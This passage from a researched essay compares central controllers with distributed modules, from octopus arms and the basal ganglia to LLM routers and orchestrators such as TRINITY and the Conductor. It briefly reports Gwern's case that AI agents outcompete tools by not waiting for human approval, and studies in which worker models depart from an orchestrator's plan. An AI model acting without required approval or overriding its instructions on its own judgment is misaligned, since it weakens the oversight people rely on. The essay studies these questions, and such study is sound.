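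Severed arms also avoid getting tangled with other arms. Nir Nesher and colleagues (2014) found that for about an hour after amputation, the suckers would grip almost anything except octopus skin. They did grip an octopus arm that the researchers had skinned, so something in the skin must prevent the grip, and the brain doesn't have to keep track of eight arms to stop them seizing each other. But live octopuses sometimes did grab severed arms, which suggests that the brain can override this rule. The brain is also needed to guide an arm by sight, because an arm can't see. When Tamar Gutnick and colleagues (2011) put food in a transparent maze, most of their octopuses learned to guide an arm to it this way. An octopus therefore does have a controller, but it can leave most of the details to the arms.

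### Broadcasting without a commander

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the human mind as something like Hearsay-II with a very small blackboard. Specialised processors for vision, language, movement and so on work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. Their outputs compete for a workspace that holds very little and broadcasts its contents to all of them. The broadcast contains information rather than orders, and each processor uses it in its own way. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses the theory to explain why people who are busy with one task can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit, since information about the gorilla may not get into the workspace.

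In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported something similar inside Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they averaged over a thousand texts to find the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. Only a few dozen of these patterns are noticeably active at any moment. The researchers call this part of the model's activity the J-space, and it never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in a layer.

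Gurnee and colleagues then edited the J-space. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without writing the word. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Edits like this redirected the answers to 70% of such two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test for broadcasting, they made the same swap, such as France for China, in several questions to see whether the answers about capital, language and continent would all change. Across four kinds of concept, this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. Most failures occurred when the original concept was barely present in the J-space, so either the model was doing that work elsewhere or the method had missed it.

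Plenty of processing bypasses the J-space. When researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and changed "Spanish" to "French" in its J-space, it named the language as French and offered Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Suppressing the most active J-space patterns across many layers reduced performance on two-step reasoning almost to zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification.

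This is good evidence that flexible reasoning in these models depends on a small shared store, which training produced without anyone designing it. It is weaker evidence that they work without a controller, because Gurnee and colleagues don't show that the rest of the model consists of separate modules, and they haven't identified what decides which information gets into the J-space. In some of their experiments the user's request decided this, so the user did part of a controller's job. For example, the length of a line of text appeared in the J-space when the question required it, but not when the model only had to break the line in the right place.

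Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, welcome the result as a landmark. They helped to develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory and wrote at Anthropic's invitation, so they are well informed but hardly neutral. They argue that a system that routes information flexibly also has to monitor itself, by detecting its errors and estimating what it can do. If they are right, a system that works by broadcasting still has to make judgments, although a separate part need not make them.

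### AI services without a unitary agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that even very advanced AI needs no central controller other than people. Many writers had expected a single agent that pursued its own goals and rewrote itself to become more intelligent. Drexler pointed out that improving AI consists of tasks such as designing, training and testing systems, which developers could automate one by one. The result would be a growing range of services, including one that develops new services. Each would do a bounded job with bounded resources and then stop. Together they could do anything a general agent could, though none would have long-term goals. People would set the goals and choose among competing plans.

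Gwern Branwen had already made an economic argument against this kind of arrangement in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that competition favours agents because a system that acts for itself doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, and it can learn more by choosing what to try next. Long projects also require someone to remember why a decision was made when its consequences appear months later, and a service that does this well starts to look like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

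Drexler's claim that general ability doesn't logically require a unitary agent still holds, but it has been less accurate as a forecast. Companies do sell AI as services, and Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, describe common protocols that are beginning to connect agents from different developers. But the same few general models do most of the different jobs, and developers increasingly let them run for long stretches. *SemaClaw* describes something of a compromise, in which a language model draws up a graph of subtasks and an ordinary scheduler with no judgement runs them in order. The design is partly a response to what its developers call pseudo-orchestration, where a model that is supposed to delegate does most of the reasoning itself.

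Keeping each part within bounds doesn't guarantee that the whole system will behave well, either. Qi and colleagues warn that one invented fact or misdirected message can pass from agent to agent until nobody can tell where the failure began.

### Teams of language models, with and without an orchestrator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with several kinds of team on the same tasks. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages with each other over several rounds and settle on an answer. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task, checks the results and combines them, and the workers communicate only with it. A hybrid team adds some direct contact between workers. The study covers 260 combinations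 of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same total reasoning budget, so a team couldn't do better just by using more reasoning.

The table gives the single agent's success rate and each team's change relative to it.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
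| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

How well a team performs depends far more on the type of task than on whether it has an orchestrator. A financial question can be split up, so one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Making a wall in Minecraft, however, takes three quick steps that depend on one another. The centralised teams assigned "research the recipe" and "check the inventory" separately, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. On a sixth set of tasks, which involved typing commands into a computer, centralised teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent and independent teams did 1.7% better, but both results come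 from only 20 tasks per model. Across all the tasks and types of team, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%.

Decentralised teams beat centralised ones on three of the five rows and lost on two, so the results don't support always appointing an orchestrator. Doing without one saved few turns, as decentralised teams took 26.1 on average and centralised teams 27.7, against 7.2 for a single agent. The decentralised teams also still had central elements, since the researchers fixed the number of rounds and the decision rule.

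Teams in the study failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. The study's error amplification figures are much larger, at 17.2 times for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. They seem to favour a central checker, but they are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification on its own no longer predicted performance. Their breakdown of mistakes is more informative. Agents lost track of something already established in 24.1% of cases in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised ones, so most of the improvement comes from having any checker, central or not.

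Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This pattern held in 94% of the combinations of model and task they checked on two of the benchmarks, but the statistical term that tests it most directly was only suggestive after they corrected for the number of tests. If the pattern holds up, better models will push more tasks past that threshold, and the practical alternative to a team with a controller will often be a single agent. The best team size is less clear. Kim and colleagues argue that, on a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little room to reason. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient size for building applications at about eight, based on the computation each agent uses rather than how often the team succeeds.

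Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models in the same team for web research. With all three companies' models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. With Anthropic's models, the team with the weak orchestrator also beat a team made up entirely of strong models, by 0.42 to 0.32. This is probably the source of the 31% advantage for weak orchestrators that *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* cites. With OpenAI's and Google's models, mixing made centralised teams worse. In a wider set of 13 mixed teams, the centralised ones scored on average 12.6 percentage points below comparable teams of strong models. So on this task, a weak orchestrator usually lowered a team's score, but by less than weak workers did.

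## Choosing which module acts

The orchestrators in Kim and colleagues' teams had several jobs. A selector only chooses which module acts next, so it looks like the least demanding kind of controller.

### Competition and a supervisor

People make many choices of this kind without noticing. Somebody driving home brakes, changes gear and signals while talking to a passenger. Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, explain such behaviour with two mechanisms, the simpler of which accounts for most of it. They assume that each well-learned action has a schema, a stored program for carrying it out. Selecting the schema for driving activates the schemas for steering, braking and overtaking. Each activated schema has an activation value, which rises when the situation matches the schema's cue, such as a red light for braking. Schemas that need the same hand or foot lower each other's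 values. An action starts when its schema's value passes a threshold.

Norman and Shallice call this contention scheduling. Selection depends only on the activation values, so no part of the process compares the merits of braking and overtaking.

The second mechanism, the supervisory attentional system, operates when an action is new or poorly learned, when a mistake would be dangerous, or when the situation requires planning. It can only raise some schemas' activation values and lower others; the competition still selects the schema. For example, a driver who means to buy milk on the way home needs the supervisory system to lower the activation of the schema for her usual turn. If her attention lapses, the values return to normal, and she may well arrive home without the milk.

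The theory predicts that attention matters most when an action begins, and some experiments fit this. People responded more slowly to a signal at the start or end of a movement than to one in the middle. The theory also fits the difficulty that some people have with unfamiliar tasks after frontal lobe damage. But Norman and Shallice concede that many experiments on attention concern perception and don't test their ideas directly.

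The theory also explains how the supervisor influences the competition much better than how it decides which schema to favour. Baddeley later adopted the supervisor as a sketch of his central executive, which therefore had the same homunculus problem. Still, the theory usefully separates routine choices, which take no intelligence, from interventions in the routine, which use whatever intelligence the system needs.

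### A switch in the brain

Even if modules can settle a conflict by inhibiting one another, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) argue in *The basal ganglia* that brains benefit from a central selector, partly because it requires fewer links when there are many modules. When each of *n* modules inhibits all the others, the network needs *n*(*n* − 1) links. With a central selector, each module needs one link to the selector and one back, for a total of 2*n*. Both arrangements need six links for three modules, but for 20 modules, mutual inhibition needs 380 and a central selector needs 40. Adding a twenty-first module would take 40 more links with mutual inhibition and two more with a central selector.

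They also argue that evolution can improve a separate switch without disturbing the modules. When selection emerges from the links between modules, a change that improves a module in some other way may also alter which one acts.

Redgrave and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia, the structures that open the gates in the working-memory models, are the vertebrate brain's central selector. At rest, their output cells fire steadily and block the routes from the brain's command systems to the muscles. The command systems also send signals to the basal ganglia, and the strongest signal stops the firing that blocks its sender's route. That system's commands can then reach the muscles, while the other routes stay blocked.

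A good switch also has to avoid dithering. An animal that is about equally hungry and thirsty might eat a little, become slightly more thirsty than hungry, drink a little, and keep switching all day. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that selecting a module strengthens its signal, so an animal that starts eating continues for a while.

Some evidence suggests that choosing an action and carrying it out depend on different parts of the brain. When researchers used drugs to block the basal ganglia's inhibition of movement in rats, the animals seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and trying to bite it. They still coordinated their heads and mouths without difficulty, so that coordination evidently happens outside the basal ganglia. Rats can also eat, groom and defend themselves after losing most of the forebrain, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal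 ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours.

The striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia, takes up roughly the same share of the forebrain in all classes of vertebrates, although the cortex has grown enormously in mammals. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the competing systems became more numerous and sophisticated without the switch that selects among them growing in proportion. This is weak evidence that a selector can stay simple as its modules improve, because a striatum that keeps the same share of a growing forebrain is also growing.

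The switch can be simple only if its inputs are easy to compare. Hunger, thirst and fear have to be measured on the same scale, which Redgrave and colleagues call a common currency. They suggest that it could be the overall intensity of firing in each command system, whatever the command. Evolution and learning then have to set how strongly each need or threat registers on that scale, so that a faint rustle in the grass can outweigh strong hunger. An exaggerated signal would distort the choice, as an exaggerated bid does in Smith's contract net.

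Redgrave and colleagues present this as a framework that still needs checking against detailed findings. They don't think the basal ganglia do all the brain's selecting, and they suspect that the switch itself works partly by mutual inhibition over short distances.

### How good a selector has to be

A selector that gets no reliable bids needs its own knowledge of which module suits which problem. Suppose module A solves 70% of a set of problems, module B solves 60%, and both solve the same 45%. Then only A solves 25% of the problems, only B solves another 15%, and at least one of them solves 85%.

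The selector's choice matters only for the 40% of problems that exactly one module can solve. If it picks the right module for a fraction *p* of those, the system's score in percent is

45 + 40*p*.

Always using module A scores 70, so the selector helps only if *p*, its chance of picking correctly, is above 25 ÷ 40 = 0.625. Tossing a coin scores 65, which is worse than having no selector. A selector that picks correctly four times out of five scores 77, and a perfect one scores 85.

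The selector can do this without solving any of the problems. If all the problems that only B can solve are about tides, and none of the problems that only A can solve are, a selector that detects the word "tide" will score 85.

No selector, however intelligent, can make up for modules that fail on the same problems. If module A solves 70% of problems and module B solves 60%, all of which A also solves, a perfect selector does no better than always using A. If the two modules have the same scores but never fail on the same problem, a perfect selector solves every problem. A designer with a mediocre team may therefore gain more by adding a module with different weaknesses than by improving the selector.

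### Gates inside a language model

Many large language models contain very simple selectors. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small gate. For each word or part of a word, the gate multiplies the model's current representation of the text by a table of learned weights, which gives every expert a score. Only the few highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds their outputs in proportion to their scores. If the representation is 4,000 numbers long and there are eight experts, the gate has 32,000 weights, while each expert may have more than 100 million.

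Training adjusts the gate and the experts together, so the experts adapt to the inputs the gate sends them. This helps explain why such a small gate is enough. A selector that chooses between finished models lacks this advantage, because those models did not adapt to its choices during training.

### TRINITY

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRINITY*, tested how small a selector of finished models can be. Their system, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, has a coordinator built on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It chooses from a pool of seven. Three of these, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, were among the strongest models of 2025. The rest are open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, at least 45 times as many as the coordinator. (One of them, Qwen3-32B, counts twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.)

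At each turn, the coordinator reads the question and everything the other models have written so far. A small extra layer converts 1,024 numbers from the coordinator's internal state into ten scores, seven for the models and three for the roles they can play. The system ignores any text the coordinator writes. A thinker plans or criticises, a worker carries out steps of the solution, and a verifier accepts the answer or asks for a revision. The selected model receives the transcript with a standard prompt for its role and adds its reply. The process stops when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

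The extra layer has 10,240 weights. Xu and colleagues also trained 9,216 scaling factors inside the small language model, for a total of 19,456 trained parameters. They used separable CMA-ES, an evolutionary method. At each step, the program creates about 32 slightly different versions of the parameters and tries each one 16 times. It then averages the versions, giving more weight to those that did better, and starts again from the result. It also adjusts how widely it varies each parameter. The only feedback is whether the final answer was right, so nobody has to tell the coordinator which model is good at what.

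On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the coordinator scored 61.5% when trained with the evolutionary method but only 25.3% when trained with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Each parameter affects the outcome so little that REINFORCE apparently couldn't distinguish its effect from noise.

Xu and colleagues report that TRINITY beat every model in its pool on the four sets of questions they trained it for, even when a single model could write five times as much or reflect on its answer over five turns. They then tried it, without further training, on four tests not used in its training. AIME is a mathematics competition, BigCodeBench tests programming, GPQA-D consists of difficult science questions, and MT-Bench tests conversation. MT-Bench is scored out of ten, and the other three scores are percentages.

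| | AIME | BigCodeBench | GPQA-D | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRINITY | 50.00 | 35.80 | 76.82 | 9.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.67 | 35.10 | 75.25 | 9.37 |
| GPT-5 | 46.67 | 33.80 | 72.73 | 9.35 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 35.33 | 35.80 | 67.30 | 9.28 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.33 | 20.90 | 59.09 | 8.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 30.00 | 24.30 | 51.01 | 8.43 |
| Qwen3-32B, direct | 20.00 | 23.00 | 54.05 | 9.03 |
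| Gemma-3-27B | 20.00 | 20.30 | 33.33 | 8.76 |

TRINITY comes first or ties for first on every test, but its lead is small. It leads by one question out of 30 on AIME and by about three out of 198 on GPQA-D.

On LiveCodeBench, Xu and colleagues also removed the limit on how much the models could write. TRINITY then scored 86.2%, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5, 67.2% for Gemini and 46.5% for Claude. With only two turns it scored 82.3%, slightly less than GPT-5 alone, so its lead on this test seems to depend on taking several turns as well as choosing the right model.

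They also compared TRINITY with a "per-question best", which counts a question as solved if any of the seven models got it right alone. A selector that picked one model per question and used its answer could do no better than this. TRINITY came close on three of the four sets it had trained for, all except RLPR, a set of general reasoning questions. Since TRINITY can plan, answer and revise over several turns, coming close to this limit doesn't mean it nearly always picked the right model.

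### How much of this was selection?

Xu and colleagues tested what choosing between models contributes by fixing the model and letting the coordinator choose only the roles. The scores on the four training tasks are percentages. MATH500 contains mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| Task | TRINITY | GPT-5 only | Gemini 2.5 Pro only | Claude 4 Sonnet only |
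|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 88.00 | 75.66 | 83.05 | 82.25 |
| MMLU | 91.56 | 90.74 | 79.41 | 88.23 |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.46 | 59.54 | 46.51 | 39.09 |
| RLPR | 40.72 | 37.87 | 43.00 | 34.90 |
| Average | 70.44 | 65.95 | 62.99 | 61.12 |

Choosing between models scored about 4.5 points higher on average than always using the best single model. A coordinator that chose models but not roles averaged 67.02, so choosing models and choosing roles both helped. On RLPR, however, always using Gemini worked better than choosing between models.

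A much simpler selector would achieve most of the gain. If it could tell which of the four tests a question came from, and sent programming and MMLU questions to GPT-5 and the others to Gemini, it would average 69.1 on the figures above, only 1.4 points below TRINITY. This rule benefits from hindsight, since it uses the test results to pick the models. But the coordinator's internal states separate the four tests perfectly, so much of TRINITY's success may come from recognising the kind of question.

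Xu and colleagues conclude that a coordinator "need not be as capable as the underlying agents". In another comparison that supports this, they prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the models and roles instead, and it did worse than the small coordinator on all four training tasks. Gemini's average was 53.76 in their results table but 64.14 in their text. Gemini has far more general ability than the 0.6-billion-parameter coordinator, but it hadn't been trained with this pool of seven models and had trouble keeping track of their strengths, which the small coordinator had learned in training. A fairer test of whether general ability helps a selector would be to train a large coordinator in the same way.

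The conclusion also has limits. TRINITY's coordinator leaves planning and checking to much larger models, which act as thinkers and verifiers. Sakana AI's Conductor does more, since it writes instructions for the other models. Xu and colleagues also searched for the combination of models and tasks where giving each task to its best model would bring the largest gain over using a single model. A company whose models complement each other less should expect a smaller gain.

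### Where selectors fail

Newer models have overtaken those in TRINITY's pool, but *LLMRouterBench* (2026) provides broader evidence on routers, selectors that send each question to one language model. It compares ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 sets of questions. Most of the methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline.

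*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores from that benchmark. Picking a model at random scored 48.79, and always using the best single model scored 68.01. The best router scored 71.94, while a perfect selector, which picks the best model for each question, would have scored 91.64. The router's gain over the best single model was about a sixth of the perfect selector's. Using hindsight to choose one model for each set of questions scored 73.10, so the best router did slightly worse than a rule based only on which set a question comes from, much like the crude selector in TRINITY's case.

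A poor router can also be worse than none. RouterDC averaged 61.33 on the same benchmark, almost seven points below the best single model. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, RouterDC did worse on RLPR than choosing models at random.

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why routers fall so far short. They tested 21 routers on five benchmarks, and even the best configurations scored between 10.6 and 29.4 points below what choosing the best model for each question would have scored. On average, the five leading methods were only 0.22 points apart. One of the five simply looks up the most similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them.

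Most of the shortfall came from questions that few models could answer. On a benchmark with nine models, Lu and colleagues called a question hard if at most three got it right. Hard questions made up 14% of the benchmark but about 65% of the shortfall. The routers tended to choose models that were strong overall, but the right answer to a hard question often came from another model. In the example with A and B, the routers had learned that A is usually better but not how to identify the problems that only B can solve.

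Part of the gap could be luck, since with enough models one of them will often guess right. Lu and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers from each model and counted a question as solved only if most were correct. About 93% of the gap remained. Ten times as much training data, larger language encoders and more thorough training improved eight of the routers by only 1.24 points on average. So a more sophisticated selector with the same information may not do much better, at least with the methods they tried.

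Unfamiliar tasks are also difficult for a router that relies on similar past questions. TRINITY's success on new tests is only weak evidence that it can handle such tasks, because most of the tests resemble its training tasks. AIME tests mathematics, as MATH500 does, and BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench both test programming. Norman and Shallice thought that routine competition between schemas would need a supervisor when a task was unfamiliar.

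Lu and colleagues suggest showing the router the beginning of each model's attempt before it chooses a model. Similarly, a captain could let two officers each steer for ten minutes before deciding who takes the night watch. This should give the selector better information, but it would then have to judge the quality of those attempts, which may take more ability than choosing by each candidate's usual strengths.

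## Dividing the work and giving instructions

Besides choosing workers, an orchestrator has to write an instruction for each part of a problem and decide which earlier answers each worker may read. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator, from the company behind TRINITY, that sets out these three choices in three short lists. When one user needed a program to count certain stretches of a list of numbers, the Conductor told one model to develop an efficient algorithm and a second to turn "the algorithm described by the previous agent" into Python code. The second model could read the first one's answer, and its code became the system's answer.

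Those instructions take hardly any knowledge of programming. An orchestrator would need much more to work out the algorithm itself and tell a worker exactly what to type. Orchestrators' jobs can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, which may be why experiments with language models seem to disagree about how capable an orchestrator has to be. In three studies from 2026, a better orchestrator made a large difference. In two from 2025, small orchestrators directed much larger models and did slightly better than those models did alone.

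### A strong manager and a weaker worker

In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, the manager is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never sees the code, and the worker is GPT-5-mini, a cheaper and weaker model. They work on 200 real Python software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite collection. The manager reads the bug report and writes two or three small research tasks, such as finding a certain function and reporting how it handles a missing value. After reading the worker's reports, it can assign more research, for up to three rounds, and then it writes a plan. The worker edits the code, and the manager approves the result or returns it with corrections, again for up to three rounds.

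| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 directs GPT-5-mini | 124 of 200 (62%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 only reviews GPT-5-mini's work | 106 of 199 (53%) |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 101 of 200 (51%) |

The manager clearly helped GPT-5-mini, nearly all of it through investigating and planning, since reviewing alone added only two points. The pair led Sonnet working alone by four tasks, which could easily be chance. Its practical benefit is lower cost. By the author's estimates, the pair used about a fifth as much of the expensive model's processing, although its total processing was more than twice as large.

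On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini also managed another GPT-5-mini. This pair solved 21, compared with 22 for GPT-5-mini alone and 32 for GPT-5-mini managed by Sonnet. The weak manager's plans were plausible but named nonexistent files or missed the cause of the bug, and the worker followed them closely. The pair used about five times as much processing as GPT-5-mini alone.

The author concludes that directing requires "a genuine capability gap" in the manager's favour, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. A loss of one task in 50 means very little, especially as the author found that results for the same arrangement could vary by ten percentage points between runs on small sets of tasks. The difference between 21 and 32 is better evidence, but it shows only that Sonnet is a better manager than GPT-5-mini. To find out whether the gap itself matters, the author would have had to let Sonnet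 manage another Sonnet. The author also never tested a weak manager with a strong worker, so the results don't show whether GPT-5-mini would have helped or hindered Sonnet.

### Varying the orchestrator and the workers

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the size of both the orchestrator and the workers it directed, using only models from the Qwen3 family. The orchestrator had 8 billion (8B) or 32 billion (32B) parameters, and the workers ranged from 1.7B to 32B. The three workers could search the web, run Python code and read files, and they communicated only with the orchestrator. The researchers could also switch on reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it acts, separately for the orchestrator and the workers.

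The table shows the percentage of questions each combination answered correctly on GAIA, a test whose questions require several steps and tool use.

| Orchestrator | 1.7B workers | 8B workers | 32B workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no reasoning | 7.9 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| 8B, only the orchestrator reasons | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| 32B, orchestrator and workers reason | 22.4 | 21.2 | 23.6 |

The 8B orchestrator did better with larger workers when it didn't reason, but worker size hardly mattered when it did. The scores are consistent with a test of 165 questions, in which case the last 0.6 points would be one question.

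Żywot and colleagues conclude that the system's performance depends mainly on the orchestrator's capacity. In their table, the larger orchestrator wasn't reliably better, so I don't take this to be a finding about size.

With 8B workers and reasoning turned on for both orchestrator and workers, the 8B orchestrator scored 24.8 and the 32B orchestrator scored 21.2. Letting the 8B orchestrator reason raised its score by about ten points, far more than quadrupling its size did.

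With the 8B orchestrator and 32B workers, a weaker model manages stronger ones. This setup scored 23.6, about the same as a single 32B model that reasoned and used the tools itself (23.0), so the weaker manager didn't lower the score, but it gained very little from its stronger workers. Dividing the work also added little on GAIA, where a single 8B model with reasoning and tools scored 21.8. It helped more on the AIME mathematics problems, raising the 8B score from 40 to 55.

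*OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) tested more combinations on a narrower kind of work. Its system answers questions about the energy use of buildings, such as how costs would change with a more efficient cooling system and a larger battery. An orchestrator assigns the steps to 11 specialists, which have 72 software tools between them. The study tried five models in each role, for 25 pairings. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest, and the others had 30, 9, 4 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each pairing handled 53 requests with three ways of planning, for a total of 3,975 runs.

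The orchestrator affected accuracy much more than the specialists did. With GPT-4o-mini as the orchestrator, accuracy stayed high even when the specialists were small, while better specialists helped little when the orchestrator was weak. If the orchestrator sends a step to the wrong specialist or puts the steps in the wrong order, a good specialist can do little to correct the error. Half the runs scored above 70%, 46.1% scored below 30%, and very few fell in between, which fits the idea that one early mistake usually ruined the rest of the run.

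Larger models weren't always better here either. The 4B model failed completely in 49.3% of its runs, compared with 45.2% for the 1.7B model. The 30B model did slightly worse than the 9B model in several pairings, perhaps because it sometimes ran out of time on the available computers, or because the 9B model came from a different family.

The orchestrator did much better when it had less to read at once. When it received full descriptions of every tool and planned in one step, the system used only 22% of the right tools on average. When it first picked tools by name and then read the descriptions of only those, the figure rose to 69%. A designer can therefore help a weaker orchestrator by giving it less to read. A more capable one can apparently handle the extra detail, since GPT-4o-mini could exceed 90% accuracy even with the one-step method.

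### When workers depart from the plan

A capable specialist may not follow its orchestrator's plan. Jiang and colleagues examined the 2,650 runs where the orchestrator had specified which tools to use, and found that specialists followed the plan in 82.7% of them. The rate was 86.6% when the specialists were smaller than the orchestrator, and about 8% lower when they were larger. Average accuracy was 52.5% when specialists followed the plan, and 26.2% lower when they did not.

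This is fair evidence that stronger workers override plans more often. It is weaker evidence that overriding causes failure, because the benchmark measures accuracy by counting how many of the expected tools the system used. A specialist that leaves out an expected tool automatically lowers the score, while one that adds an unnecessary tool does not. Omissions made up 59% of the departures from the plan and lowered accuracy the most, while additions made no significant difference. A confusing request could also cause both a departure from the plan and a poor result, without one causing the other.

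Less capable workers also did harm when they changed the orchestrator's plan, and the losses were largest when the specialists were two sizes below the orchestrator. The smallest model followed plans least often, at 77.9%. A worker may depart from a plan because it sees a better way or because it can't follow the plan, and these figures don't separate the two reasons.

One kind of departure from the plan, in which specialists kept the planned tools but changed the values they entered, raised accuracy by 9.9%. The software experiment in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* also suggests that some freedom helps. The worker solved 26 of 50 tasks when it had to follow the manager's plan exactly, 27 when it could use its own judgement throughout, and 32 when it had freedom on the first attempt and strict instructions on later ones. The first attempt showed the manager what the code was like, so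 the manager's corrections could be more precise. In one earlier trial, the worker fixed a bug only because it added a setting that the plan had left out. The manager couldn't have asked about that setting, because the worker's reports hadn't mentioned it. This is a small-scale example of Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the man on the spot, though results from 50 tasks are only suggestive.

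### Small orchestrators of larger models

The Conductor has 7 billion parameters and directs the same seven models as TRINITY. Nielsen and colleagues trained it on 960 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. For each problem, the Conductor wrote 64 plans, and the system carried them out. A plan earned 1 if the final answer was right, 0.5 if it was wrong and 0 if the program couldn't read the plan. Training then made the higher-scoring kinds of plan more likely. The Conductor knew the models only by number, so it had to learn from results what each was good at.

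With tight limits on how much the workers could write, the Conductor averaged 72.35% on new questions from the four tests it had trained for, compared with 64.14% for the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The advantage shrank when Nielsen and colleagues lifted the limits. Across seven tests, three of them new to the Conductor, it averaged 77.27% and GPT-5 averaged 74.78%. On LiveCodeBench, it led by about one point.

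In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B orchestrator that calls a tool or another model, reads the result and decides what to do next, for up to 50 turns. Training rewarded correct answers, low cost, speed and following the user's tool preferences. They then gave several models without this training the same job, with the same tools and workers. They also repeated the test with a new set of workers that the trained orchestrator had never used and that excluded GPT-5.

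The table gives percentage scores on two tests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of very difficult questions from many disciplines, and FRAMES tests reasoning about facts.

| Orchestrator | HLE, original workers | HLE, new workers | FRAMES, original workers | FRAMES, new workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 30.6 | 12.6 | 68.9 | 34.9 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 25.8 | 13.9 | 57.9 | 32.7 |
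| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.7 | 13.2 | 52.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8 | 14.7 | 74.2 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.6 | 17.8 | 72.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 16.4 | 57.5 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 37.1 | 22.0 | 76.3 | 73.8 |

With the original workers, the untrained 8B model was a better orchestrator than GPT-5. It succeeded mainly because it passed much of the work to GPT-5, while GPT-5 passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 did much better, scoring 35.1 on HLE, when it had only search and code tools and no other models to call.

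With the new workers, the untrained 8B model fell to last place on HLE, which showed that the habit could not replace judgement. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 did better than the other untrained orchestrators. The trained 8B model came first with both sets of workers.

It beat GPT-5 with basic tools by only two points on HLE, but it cost an average of 9.2 cents per question across the two tests, compared with 30.2 cents for GPT-5. On a third test, τ²-Bench, which involves carrying out tasks through software functions, it scored 80.2 and GPT-5 scored 77.7. That lead is doubtful because OpenAI had reported 84.2 for GPT-5, a result that Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

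### Does training make up for ability?

The simplest explanation for the conflict is that the two small orchestrators had been trained for the job, while the orchestrators in the 2026 studies had not. Training raised the same 8B model's score from 30.6 to 37.1 on HLE with the original workers, and from 34.9 to 73.8 on FRAMES with the new ones. Su and colleagues had varied the available tools and prices during training, so the model couldn't just memorise one team. It also had a description of each worker, which another model had written based on that worker's attempts at ten tasks.

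General ability can replace some of this training. Nielsen and colleagues put GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Conductor's place without training them. GPT-5 did badly when all seven workers were available, partly because it gave the final check to weak models that spoiled the format of the answer. Both models did much better when they could choose from only the three strongest workers.

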